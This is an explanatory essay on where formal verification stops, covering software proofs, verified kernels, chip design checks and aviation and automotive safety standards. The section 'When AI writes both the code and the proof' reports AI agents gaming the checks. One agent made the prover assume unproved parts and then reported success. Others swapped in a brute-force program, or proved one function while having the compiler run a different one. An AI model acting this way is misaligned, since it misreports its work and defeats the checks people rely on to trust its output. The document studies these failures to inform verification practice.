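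Even a good manual can be a poor basis for a specification. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues verified parts of PikeOS, a system used in aircraft (*Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, 2012). According to its manual, a call that changes the priority of a running task returns the previous priority. But another task can interrupt the call and change the priority again before it returns, so the result may not be what the caller expects. The team concluded that for large systems, writing specifications had become a bigger obstacle than proving that the code meets them. They also found that verifying the whole took more work than verifying each module separately, because the modules shared data.

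When the specification is right, proof can catch errors that tests miss. In May 2026, Apple published proofs that its code for ML-KEM and for ML-DSA, a related signature method, follows the official standards. The work uncovered a missing step in an early version of the ML-DSA code that the existing tests had not caught. In rare cases, the omission would have let numbers leave their expected range and produce a wrong result. Apple's engineers also proved that each routine's output is valid input for the next. They still assume that the compiler is correct, and they had to rely on tests for some message lengths that their tool couldn't handle.

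### When AI writes both the code and the proof

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, and they wrote nearly all of the software's roughly 78,000 lines. The prover confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check. For one algorithm, FrodoKEM, Philipp supervised the work for about six hours, whereas a junior developer had needed six weeks for something comparable. That is a fortyfold reduction in human time, or about twentyfold after counting review and preparation.

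Most of these proofs establish less than "verified" suggests. For the protocols and the quantum-resistant algorithms, they show that the code never makes mistakes such as reading outside an array, but not that it computes the right function. In the code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, an agent swapped two inputs to the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof passed and the opening handshake succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independently written program. Testing the agent's program against itself would not have revealed the error, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys. The FrodoKEM code, which had a similar fault, passed every proof and the official tests for the smallest key size but failed the tests for larger ones.

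An agent also tried to bypass the prover. When it couldn't prove parts of ML-KEM, it inserted a command that made the prover assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp's instructions then forbade this use of the command. The agent later began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. Code that communicates over the network needs such exemptions, so they couldn't be banned completely, and a human still has to review them.

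*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module software projects with 2,705 specifications that the agents could not change. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects within the 90-minute limit for each. Newer models would probably do better. More than half of the 219 specifications that no agent proved were in two mathematical projects. In another project, every agent proved the rules for a single transaction, but none proved the rules for every state that a series of transactions could reach.

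People had reviewed all the specifications, yet some were still wrong. While preparing the benchmark, Ye and colleagues also let agents submit proofs that a specification was false or impossible to meet, which exposed 38 defective specifications in nine projects. In one case, one rule for decoding text required the program to accept the character "=" and another required the program to reject it. This kind of audit can catch specifications that demand too much, but not ones that demand too little.

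The software in one project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, using a fast method that is hard to reason about. Three agents replaced this method with a program that tries every assignment. The program satisfies all the specifications, none of which covers speed. For 20 workers, it would have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, which would take 77 years at a billion a second.

In another case, an agent proved one piece of code correct but set up a different one to run. It defined a route-finding function as "the correct answer", which made the proofs trivial, then told the compiler to run an ordinary algorithm instead. The program matched the reference version on 20,440 test cases, but the proofs did not cover the algorithm that ran. The benchmark now rejects any solution that tells the compiler to substitute code in this way. It also copies only the permitted parts of an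 agent's work into a fresh project, so the agent can't alter the specifications.

Similar tricks work in industrial tools. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) wrote five flawed cryptographic programs for Hax, the tool Cryspen uses to translate Rust code for its prover. All five compiled and passed their functional tests, and Hax translated them without a warning. An untrusted AI could look for the same gaps, so whoever receives its proofs would need to know exactly what the translation preserves.

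### A proved kernel inside a network

To secure a network, engineers also need computers on which a break-in to one program doesn't spread to the rest. The kernel, the core of an operating system, is responsible for this because it controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. The best-known formally verified kernel is seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. In 2009 its developers finished proving that the C code meets its specification. They later proved that, in suitable configurations, the kernel stops programs from reading or changing data without permission.

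The original proof assumed a correct compiler, and Yang and colleagues named seL4 as a project that a compiler bug could undermine. For some processors, the developers have since proved that the machine code matches the C code. The proofs still rest on several other assumptions:

- The hardware behaves as its documentation describes.
- The code that starts the kernel, and a small amount of hand-written assembly code, are correct.
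- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as network cards, are either trustworthy or restricted by hardware.

The secrecy proof also leaves out timing, so a program might still infer secret data from how long another program's operations take.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter, they used seL4 to confine unproved software, such as the camera software, to separate compartments. Professional attackers who started with control of one compartment tried for six weeks to break out and failed. During a flight in February 2017, attacks from the camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems,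 but the helicopter kept flying safely.

This is good evidence that the kernel confines a break-in to one compartment. On the helicopter, containment mattered most because losing the camera didn't endanger the flight. In an office network, the compartment an intruder enters may already hold the customer records, so the intruder has no need to leave it.

Intruders can also enter a network by routes that proofs about a kernel or a firewall don't cover:

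- They can log in with a password that an employee gave away.
- They can exploit a configuration mistake, because the kernel and the firewall enforce whatever permissions people give them.
- They can attack an unproved web server through the connections that the firewall has to allow.
- They can plant malicious code in a supplier's software update, which then arrives with a valid signature.
- They can start from a printer or an old computer that runs none of the proved software.

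Engineers could extend proofs to some of these routes. For instance, they could specify which programs may access the customer records and prove that a particular configuration blocks all others.

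## Where does formal checking stop in chip design?

Proofs about compilers and kernels assume that the processor behaves as its documentation describes. Chip designers work hard to make that true because they can't patch a finished circuit the way programmers patch software. If the first version has a serious fault, the company has to correct the design and manufacture the chip again, called a *respin*. For one of the newest manufacturing processes, the set of masks (the stencils for printing the circuit) costs more than $30 million, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026). Formal checks are therefore a routine part of chip design.

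### From a written description to silicon

Engineers describe a chip several times, in more detail each time. The first description is a written specification, for example for a processor that runs a certain instruction set at 1.5 gigahertz on less than two watts. Architects then plan the main parts, including the number of cores and the size of the caches. Designers describe those parts in *register-transfer code*, which defines what each register, a small store of bits, will hold after the next tick of the clock. Synthesis software translates this code into a *netlist*, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software places the gates and routes the wires to produce the *layout*, the shapes that the factory prints on silicon.

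| Check | What it examines | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Property checking | Register-transfer code | Formal statements that engineers wrote after reading the specification |
| Equivalence checking | Netlist | Register-transfer code |
| Static timing analysis | Netlist and layout | The length of a clock tick |
| Layout-versus-schematic comparison | Layout | Netlist |
| Design-rule checking | Layout | The factory's rules about shapes |

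In *property checking*, engineers write a statement such as "the bus never serves two cores in the same tick", and software searches for a sequence of inputs that violates it. A block with 300 bits of storage has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, too many to check one by one, so the software handles large sets of states together. When a block is too big even for that, engineers split it with assume-guarantee contracts or accept a weaker result, such as "no violation in the first 50 ticks".

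*Static timing analysis* adds up the delays along every path between registers and checks that each signal arrives before the next clock tick. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a processor with about 7.68 nanoseconds between ticks. One design change made a signal arrive 0.291 nanoseconds late. After AI agents rearranged the circuit, the slowest signal arrived 0.003 nanoseconds before it was due. The analysis needs no test inputs, but it relies on the manufacturer's delay figures. It also skips paths that engineers have listed as never used by any signal, so a mistake in that list can hide a real fault.

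The last two checks are about geometry. *Layout-versus-schematic comparison* identifies the transistors and connections that the shapes form, then checks that they match the netlist. Two wires that touch by accident show up as an extra connection. *Design-rule checking* looks for shapes that the factory can't print reliably, such as wires that are too thin or too close together.

### Two circuits for XOR

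Suppose a designer's code computes the XOR of two bits as

*P* = (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*),

and the synthesis software turns it into

*Q* = (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*).

To check that the two circuits are equivalent, a program feeds the same *a* and *b* to both and connects their outputs to one more XOR gate, which gives 1 exactly when *P* and *Q* differ. The program then uses a *SAT solver*, which searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, to look for an *a* and *b* that make the gate give 1.

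With two bits, the solver could try all four combinations. A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ combinations, so the solver has to rule out many at once by reasoning. For XOR, it could go through these cases:

- **If *P* = 1 and *Q* = 0**, then at least one bit is 1, but not both. If *a* is 1, then *b* is 0, and this makes *Q* equal 1. If *a* is 0, then *b* is 1, and this also makes *Q* equal 1. Both cases contradict *Q* = 0.
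- **If *P* = 0 and *Q* = 1**, then one bit is 1 and the other is 0, which makes *P* equal 1. This contradicts *P* = 0.

No input makes the circuits differ, so they are equivalent. If the synthesis software had wrongly produced *a* OR *b*, the solver would have returned *a* = *b* = 1, for which *P* is 0 and the faulty circuit gives 1. Anyone can confirm the difference by trying that input. When a solver finds no input that makes the circuits differ, it can output the steps of its proof as a certificate.

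Real chips also have memory. Equivalence checkers usually pair each register in the code with one in the netlist. They assume that paired registers hold the same values and check that they still will after one clock tick. If the pairs also match at the start, then by induction they match after every later tick. This divides a huge comparison into many small ones, and the induction combines their results into a proof about the whole design.

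But if the customer needed a circuit that gives 1 when the two bits are *equal*, both *P* and *Q* are wrong, and the equivalence check still passes. Every later comparison, down to the layout, would pass too. An equivalence check can find such a mistake only by comparing the code with an earlier formal description.

For processors, engineers can check a design against a formal model of the instruction set. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) presents such a proof for a design in which several cores run instructions out of order to save time. The proof holds for any number of cores. AI agents wrote most of it and could change the lemmas freely, but they needed human approval to change the hardware design or the specification. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) builds a longer chain for matrix multiplication, with five small proofs,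 each showing that a more detailed description implements the less detailed one above it. Each extra link moves the starting point closer to what the customer wants, but there is still no formal description to check the first one against.

### A missed error and a missing requirement

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The processor looked up each digit of a quotient, an integer from −2 to 2, in a table where five entries that should have been 2 were 0. Intel estimated that about one in 9 billion random divisions would go wrong. The company took a $475 million charge, mainly to replace processors.

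Division has an exact specification, so a formal check could have caught this error. Intel and its competitor AMD soon began proving that their arithmetic circuits were correct.

The Spectre attacks, which researchers published in January 2018, were a different kind of failure. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. Suppose a program reads item *i* of a list only if *i* is within the list's length, then uses the item's value to choose one of 256 places in a table. An attack takes four steps:

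1. The attacker supplies valid values of *i* until the processor learns to guess that *i* is within the list.
2. The attacker supplies an *i* that points to a secret elsewhere in memory. The processor runs ahead, reads the secret, say 42, and loads place 42 of the table into its cache.
3. The processor finds that its guess was wrong and discards the results, but place 42 stays in the cache.
4. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. Place 42 is faster than the rest, which reveals the secret.

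After a Spectre attack, every register and memory location holds exactly what the instruction set requires. Instruction sets generally don't specify how long an instruction takes, so a complete proof that the processor implements its instruction set would not have revealed the flaw. Better provers would have caught the division bug, but they couldn't have caught Spectre until somebody wrote a requirement about timing. Like other secrecy requirements, such a requirement has to compare several runs. Researchers have since written specifications of what a processor may reveal through its timing, but these cover only the leaks the researchers thought of.

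### What engineers still simulate, measure or judge

Much of a chip's value depends on how fast it runs real programs. Itoh and Kadomoto's agents added a better branch predictor to their processor. The new version used fewer clock cycles than the old one over 10 repetitions of a standard benchmark, but 9.98% more over 8,000 repetitions. It was faster up to repetition 237, then became slower and stayed that way. The fault was in another predictor, which estimates how long a read from memory should wait for earlier writes. One of its predictions made the read wait so long that the predictor never got the feedback it needed to correct itself.

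This fault affected only speed, so a proof against the instruction set would not have found it. Engineers could have written a formal property that rules out predictions that can never be corrected, but someone would have had to think of it. The agents found the fault by *emulation*, running the design on a reprogrammable chip called an FPGA. Emulating the final processor on the full benchmark took 24.5 minutes, including FPGA setup, compared with 3.91 hours in software simulation.

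Someone also has to choose the workloads. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports on Frostbite, a processor design by AI agents at the startup Architect Labs. People chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. In simulation, Frostbite was 6.02 times as efficient as a simple conventional core on those ten but 3.83 times on the other 15. A buyer with different programs might see a different figure.

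Digital checks also leave out several physical and practical matters:

- **Firmware.** This is the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. Proofs about the hardware often assume that the firmware uses only permitted settings, and companies may rewrite it long after the chip is finished.
- **Analog behaviour.** Radios, sensors and power regulators work with continuous voltages that vary with temperature and small differences in manufacturing. Engineers simulate a selection of these conditions.
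- **Power.** Consumption depends on the workload. MLSysBook's *What the Architect Owns* warns designers not to treat a quick estimate of average power as evidence that a chip can cope with sustained heat.

Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that come out working, is a matter of probability. If defects land at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the share of chips of area *A* without any defect is

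e^(−*AD*).

With a defect density of *D* = 0.1 per square centimetre, about 90% of 1-square-centimetre chips have no defects, but only about 55% of 6-square-centimetre chips do. Architects can improve the yield by making chips smaller or adding spare circuits. Proofs about the design don't change these figures, so factories test every chip.

### How often the first version works

Siemens EDA, which sells chip design software, has surveyed engineers with Wilson Research Group since 2007. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, 320 on chip projects and 284 on FPGA projects. Only 5% of those on chip projects reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024, according to *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a blog post by Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist.

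| Survey year | First-silicon success | How Siemens found participants, by its 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Sample provider |

Foster's summary lists logic errors among the major causes of respins, along with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing, but unlike the older surveys, it gives no percentages. Siemens' *Part 12*, a post on the 2020 results, ranks logic errors first and gives figures of 41% for analog circuit tuning, 11% for safety features and 10% for security features. A respin can have several causes, so the survey's percentages add up to more than 100 and can't be used to calculate *f*, the share of failures that certificates could prevent. Most of the logic errors were design mistakes, but engineers also often complained of wrong, incomplete or changing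 specifications.

SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists the five leading causes in 2022 as logic, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield, in that order. Formal checks can prevent many logic errors and some clocking errors, but they do much less to prevent problems with analog circuits, power consumption and yield.

Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that the hardest failures increasingly occur where "separately verified assumptions meet". A product can fail under real operating conditions even when each block is correct and every formal property passes. This explanation fits what is known about contracts, but it is Siemens's interpretation and the survey didn't measure it.

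Another reason for caution is that Siemens profits if companies worry about verification. The title of Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* comes from a Siemens executive's description of the 2024 result, and the article also covers the company's new verification tools. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), the 2024 change in recruitment makes earlier results hard to compare with later ones, so part of the fall from 24% to 14.4% may come from asking different people. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that year's participants came from industry lists, which conflicts with the 2026 account.

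The fall from 14.4% to 5% is easier to trust. If all 320 chip participants answered, 5% is 16 people, and chance alone would rarely move such a figure by more than two or three percentage points. But the mix of projects could have changed. The 2026 survey had many participants working on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says that the decline up to 2024 was especially steep among companies such as carmakers that used to buy chips and now design their own, so inexperience may also have contributed. Foster writes that the study doesn't establish a single cause for the decline.

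### Chips designed by AI agents

AI agents now carry out the whole sequence of design steps. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) used separate agents, directed by a main agent, to test the code, produce the layout and fit the result into a standard chip frame. *Design Conductor* (March 2026) reported that its agent had turned a 219-word description into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The layout uses a model manufacturing process created for research, which no factory offers.

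The agent checked this processor mainly by simulation. It tested each module, then ran programs on the design and compared the results with those from Spike, a software model of the RISC-V instruction set. One comparison exposed an instruction that ran even though a jump should have cancelled it. Spike couldn't show whether the processor was fast enough. When the description set no limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower design.

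By May, a new version of the system had designed an accelerator for language models in 80 hours, along with several smaller circuits. The agent tested one of these, which adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers, on 918,000 pairs of inputs, including known difficult cases. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, so it tested about one in 20 trillion. If all the tests had been random, they would have had about a one in 10,000 chance of catching an error as rare as the Pentium's. An adder is small enough for engineers to prove correct, so existing tools could close this gap. The accelerator is harder to check. Because simulation servers were scarce, the agent could test it on a complete language model only with a context of 64 tokens.

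Some projects use formal checks on AI agents' work. AI Beat's *When the Agent Designs the Chip* describes auto-arch-tournament, in which an agent proposes changes to a processor and the system keeps only those that pass formal checks and make the processor faster. The agent proposed 73 changes in under ten hours, and the system kept ten, which together raised the benchmark score by 92%. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing AI agents on evenings and weekends proved a theorem about a network circuit and sent the circuit to be manufactured.

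In other projects, AI also writes the checks. According to a summary of *Redwood* (2026), two human architects at Architect Labs wrote the specification for an AI accelerator, and an AI system produced the code, test environments, formal proofs and firmware in under two weeks. The AI can misread the specification in the same way when it writes the design and the properties to be proved, so people still have to read the properties or have someone write them independently.

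Agents still fail most of the harder benchmarks. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) gave six agents 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, each from specification to layout. Independent checks accepted 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones. Many failures came from interactions between design stages that the agents had not accounted for. In *AIChipBench* (2026), the best agents scored about 25 out of 100. The score multiplies the share of attempts that produce a correct design by the share that improve an existing one, so an agent that succeeds half the time at both would score 25.

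Krishna and colleagues say that human review is now the main bottleneck. Their newer system can write a detailed specification from a rough concept. This saves engineers a lot of work, but it means that people check everything else against a specification that an AI also wrote. At Architect Labs, the team deleted the agents' first, 141-page specification for Frostbite after the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible. The circuit design would not have exposed a specification for a chip that could be built but was wrong for its users.

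## How do safety standards divide requirements, and what do they leave to judgement?

A wrong specification for a car or an aircraft can kill people, so both industries follow standards for turning a goal such as "nobody gets hurt" into requirements for individual parts. The main ones are ISO 26262 for the electronics in road vehicles, ARP4754 for aircraft systems and DO-178C for aircraft software. Engineers can test or prove most of the detailed requirements, but they have to judge which failures would be dangerous and how drivers or pilots would react.

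### From unintended braking to a line of code

An automatic emergency brake uses a radar and a camera to detect obstacles. Under ISO 26262, engineers start with an *item definition*, which describes what the function does, which components belong to it and how it interacts with the rest of the car. They then list ways it could malfunction and the situations in which that would matter. One case is full braking on a clear motorway with another car close behind. The team rates this case on three scales:

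| Factor | Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0 to 3 | 3 | The crash could kill someone |
| Exposure | 0 to 4 | 4 | Motorway driving makes up more than 10% of driving time |
| Controllability | 0 to 3 | 3 | Fewer than 90% of the people involved could avoid harm |

If no rating is 0, adding the three ratings gives the same level as the standard's table. A total of 10 means *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL) D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 mean C, B and A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Unintended braking scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it gets level D.

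The exposure rating reflects how often cars are on motorways, and none of these ratings measures how often the brake malfunctions. The level determines how rigorously engineers must design, test and review the function.

Controllability is usually the hardest to rate. If the team decided that 90% of following drivers could avoid a crash, the rating would drop to 2 and the level to C. The team can run trials with real drivers, but it still has to choose the speed, the gap between the cars and the state of the road.

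The team next writes a *safety goal* and refines it step by step. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | The function must not brake hard when the road is clear |
| Functional | Hard braking needs confirmation from two separate ways of detecting obstacles |
| Technical | The radar and camera units each send a confirmation every 40 milliseconds, and the brake unit refuses to brake hard if either is missing |
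| Hardware | The brake unit's processor runs each instruction on two cores and compares the results |
| Software | The program rejects any confirmation whose message counter has not advanced |

A test or a proof can show that the program rejects old messages. Engineers also have to argue that each set of requirements is enough to meet the set above it. That argument gets harder towards the top, where the requirements concern roads and drivers.

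Requiring two confirmations also makes the car more likely to miss a real obstacle. If each unit independently misses one once in 1,000 times, the car will fail to brake about twice in 1,000 times. The team has to weigh this hazard against that of braking when there is no obstacle.

### Splitting a level D requirement

Developing everything to level D is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement between redundant parts, which can lower the level each part must meet. The standard calls this "ASIL decomposition". No Magic, which makes modelling software, lists the permitted splits for level D: C and A, B and B, or D and ordinary quality management. If quality management counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to 4.

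For the emergency brake, the radar unit and the camera unit could each get the requirement "do not confirm an obstacle on a clear road" at level B. Engineers write this as B(D) because some of the work, including integrating the two units, remains at level D. The limit on random hardware failures for the whole function also stays the same.

The split is valid only if the two units are sufficiently independent. If they aren't, both keep the original level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. Engineers therefore do a *dependent failure analysis*, which exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* describes as a check on whether a single event could defeat elements that are supposed to be independent. They look, for example, for a shared power supply or software library, or a mistake in a specification that both teams used. Running two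 copies of the same program generally isn't enough, because both copies contain the same bugs.

Suppose each unit fails to block a false braking request once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both units fail together with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that 1% of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables both. The shared cause alone has a probability of 0.01 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. Adding the independent failures gives

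0.00001 + (0.00099)² ≈ 0.000011,

which is about one in 91,000. The pair is eleven times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests, although each unit still fails exactly once in 1,000 demands. A certificate for each unit's failure rate would therefore be correct and would not reveal the problem.

More reliable units help less than one might expect. If each failed only once in 10,000 demands, and 1% of those failures still came from a shared cause, the pair would improve about elevenfold, instead of the hundredfold expected if failures were independent. Adding a third unit to the original pair would hardly help if the same cause could disable it too, since the one-in-100,000 chance of that cause disabling every unit would remain.

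Engineers rarely have enough data to measure the shared percentage, so they usually argue from the design that common causes are unlikely. The permitted splits don't come from a calculation like this one. Levels B and D describe how carefully people work, and no theorem shows that two parts built to level B are as safe as one built to level D.

### Braking when nothing is broken

A car's radar can misclassify a metal bridge as a stopped lorry, making the car brake hard even though every component meets its specification. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), doesn't cover this kind of hazard, and the scope of Part 9 explicitly excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems.

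ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills this gap. It concerns the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, and covers hazards caused by design limits or foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as a low bridge just after a bend. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazards, they can improve the sensors or restrict the function, for example by limiting how hard the car brakes when only the radar detects an obstacle. They also search for unknown hazards through simulation and road tests, and set a target for how rare the remaining ones must be.

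Suppose the target is at most one false hard braking in 10 million kilometres. If the true rate is *λ* per kilometre, the probability of driving *T* kilometres without one is e^(−*λT*). To rule out a rate above the target with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% at the target rate, so *λT* must be at least about 3. The test cars must drive about 30 million kilometres without a false hard braking. This calculation assumes that they use the same software as customers' cars and drive on the same kinds of roads, and somebody still has to decide whether one false braking in 10 million kilometres is acceptable.

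Limits of this kind can also undermine a split. For example, low sun can blind two cameras from different manufacturers at the same time, even though neither has failed. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* therefore extends dependent failure analysis to such limits.

### How DO-178C checks aircraft software

Aircraft engineers first classify what would happen if a function failed. ARP4754 gives guidance on developing aircraft systems, and its companion, ARP4761, describes methods of safety assessment. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) where the best-known limit on failure probability comes from. In his example, 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible failures that could destroy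 it, and none of these should happen in the fleet's lifetime, each failure must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

| Effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | Every condition separately |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | Every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |

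Nobody can test software for a billion hours, so DO-178C doesn't require a measured failure rate. At higher assurance levels, developers have to provide more evidence that the software meets its requirements. Rushby calls it a "conundrum" that more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures. One answer he discusses is that the extra evidence makes the software more likely to be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. But software can be perfect only if its requirements are right.

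Engineers following ARP4754 assign system requirements to software. From these, developers write *high-level requirements*, which describe the software's external behaviour. Romanski, quoted by Wong in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, explains that *low-level requirements* then add enough detail for programmers to write the code directly. Developers also keep *traceability* records, which link each requirement to its code and tests, and the code back to the requirements.

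Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose a requirement allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled a lever, but the programmer writes "or":

| On the ground | Lever pulled | Required result | Result of the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| No | No | Refuse | Refuse |
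| No | Yes | Refuse | Allow |
| Yes | No | Refuse | Allow |

Covering every decision means testing both of its possible outcomes, which the first two tests do without revealing the error. At level A, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This criterion, called *modified condition/decision coverage*, requires the last two tests, both of which expose the error.

Rushby points out two further benefits: developers need very detailed requirements to reach this coverage with tests based on them, and somebody has to explain any code that no such test can reach. But if a requirement is missing altogether, there may be no test or code to reveal the omission.

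Programmers sometimes need to add *derived requirements*, which don't follow from any higher-level requirement. For example, they may decide to average a sensor's last ten readings to reduce noise. Averaging also makes the output slower to reflect a change, which could be dangerous if the delay matters to the pilot. Programmers therefore have to send derived requirements back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

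A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some tests and reviews with formal proofs. *Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, reports that this saved Airbus and Dassault money because they could repeat the checks more quickly after each change. But a proof that the code averages ten readings correctly can't show that averaging them is safe for the aircraft.

Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C for the FAA, the US aviation regulator. They found that it places "foundational reliance" on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. They also found that using DO-333 did not change the form of the argument for how developers get from system requirements to high-level requirements. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* similarly describes the previous edition as "more of a correctness standard than a safety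 standard".

### Standards for AI components

A neural network doesn't fit this chain well, because nobody can write a low-level requirement for each of its weights. Coverage tests also lose most of their value, because the program that runs a network does the same multiplications and additions for every image. Testing one image can run nearly all the code but reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next.

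In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI components in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and calls for developers to set requirements for the training data, provide evidence of performance, make an explicit safety argument and monitor the component after release. For aircraft, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint group to write ARP6983/ED-324, which covers machine learning. These approaches replace some checks of individual requirements with statistical evidence, so they depend more on whether the test data resembles real use.

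The general standards change slowly. DO-178C dates from 2011. ARP4754 dates from 1996, and its latest revision, B, came out in 2023. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition, with updates for AI, would not appear before 2027. The schedule in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026) fits that prediction, because the draft of Part 8 will not reach the voting stage until October 2026.

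### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed what can happen when software follows requirements that rest on a wrong assumption. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which responded by moving the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the air.

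On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered all but the last few, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its engineers classified the effect in normal flight as "major", which allows a probability of up to one in 100,000 per flight hour. Across the 737 fleet, Boeing had recorded 25 false stall warnings in more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of faulty angle sensors. That is about one in 10 million hours, so a single sensor seemed about a hundred times more reliable than required. If the engineers had classified the effect as catastrophic,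 a single sensor would have been unacceptable however reliable it was, because the rules don't allow any single failure to have a catastrophic effect.

The classification depended on how pilots would react. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigators, lists four assumptions that Boeing based on FAA guidance, including that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and act immediately to reduce the force on their controls. Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but without simulating the faulty sensor. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots had to find the cause among these warnings, and their responses didn't match Boeing's assumptions.

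The design also changed after the main safety analysis. MCAS was originally meant only for high speeds and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations could move the tail as far as it would go. Boeing's pilots repeated the simulator assessment and kept the "major" rating. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the safety assessment covered the requirements only up to revision C. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E.

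The team found two other gaps in the analysis:

- Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would fully correct each of them before the next.
- For sensor failures, a key analysis covered only the worst combination, with one sensor lost and the other wrong. This was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore missed what one wrong sensor could now do.

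These findings concern the requirements and the assumptions behind them. Even a complete formal proof that the MCAS code met its requirements would have left the aircraft dependent on one sensor and on the pilots' reactions. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more, and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

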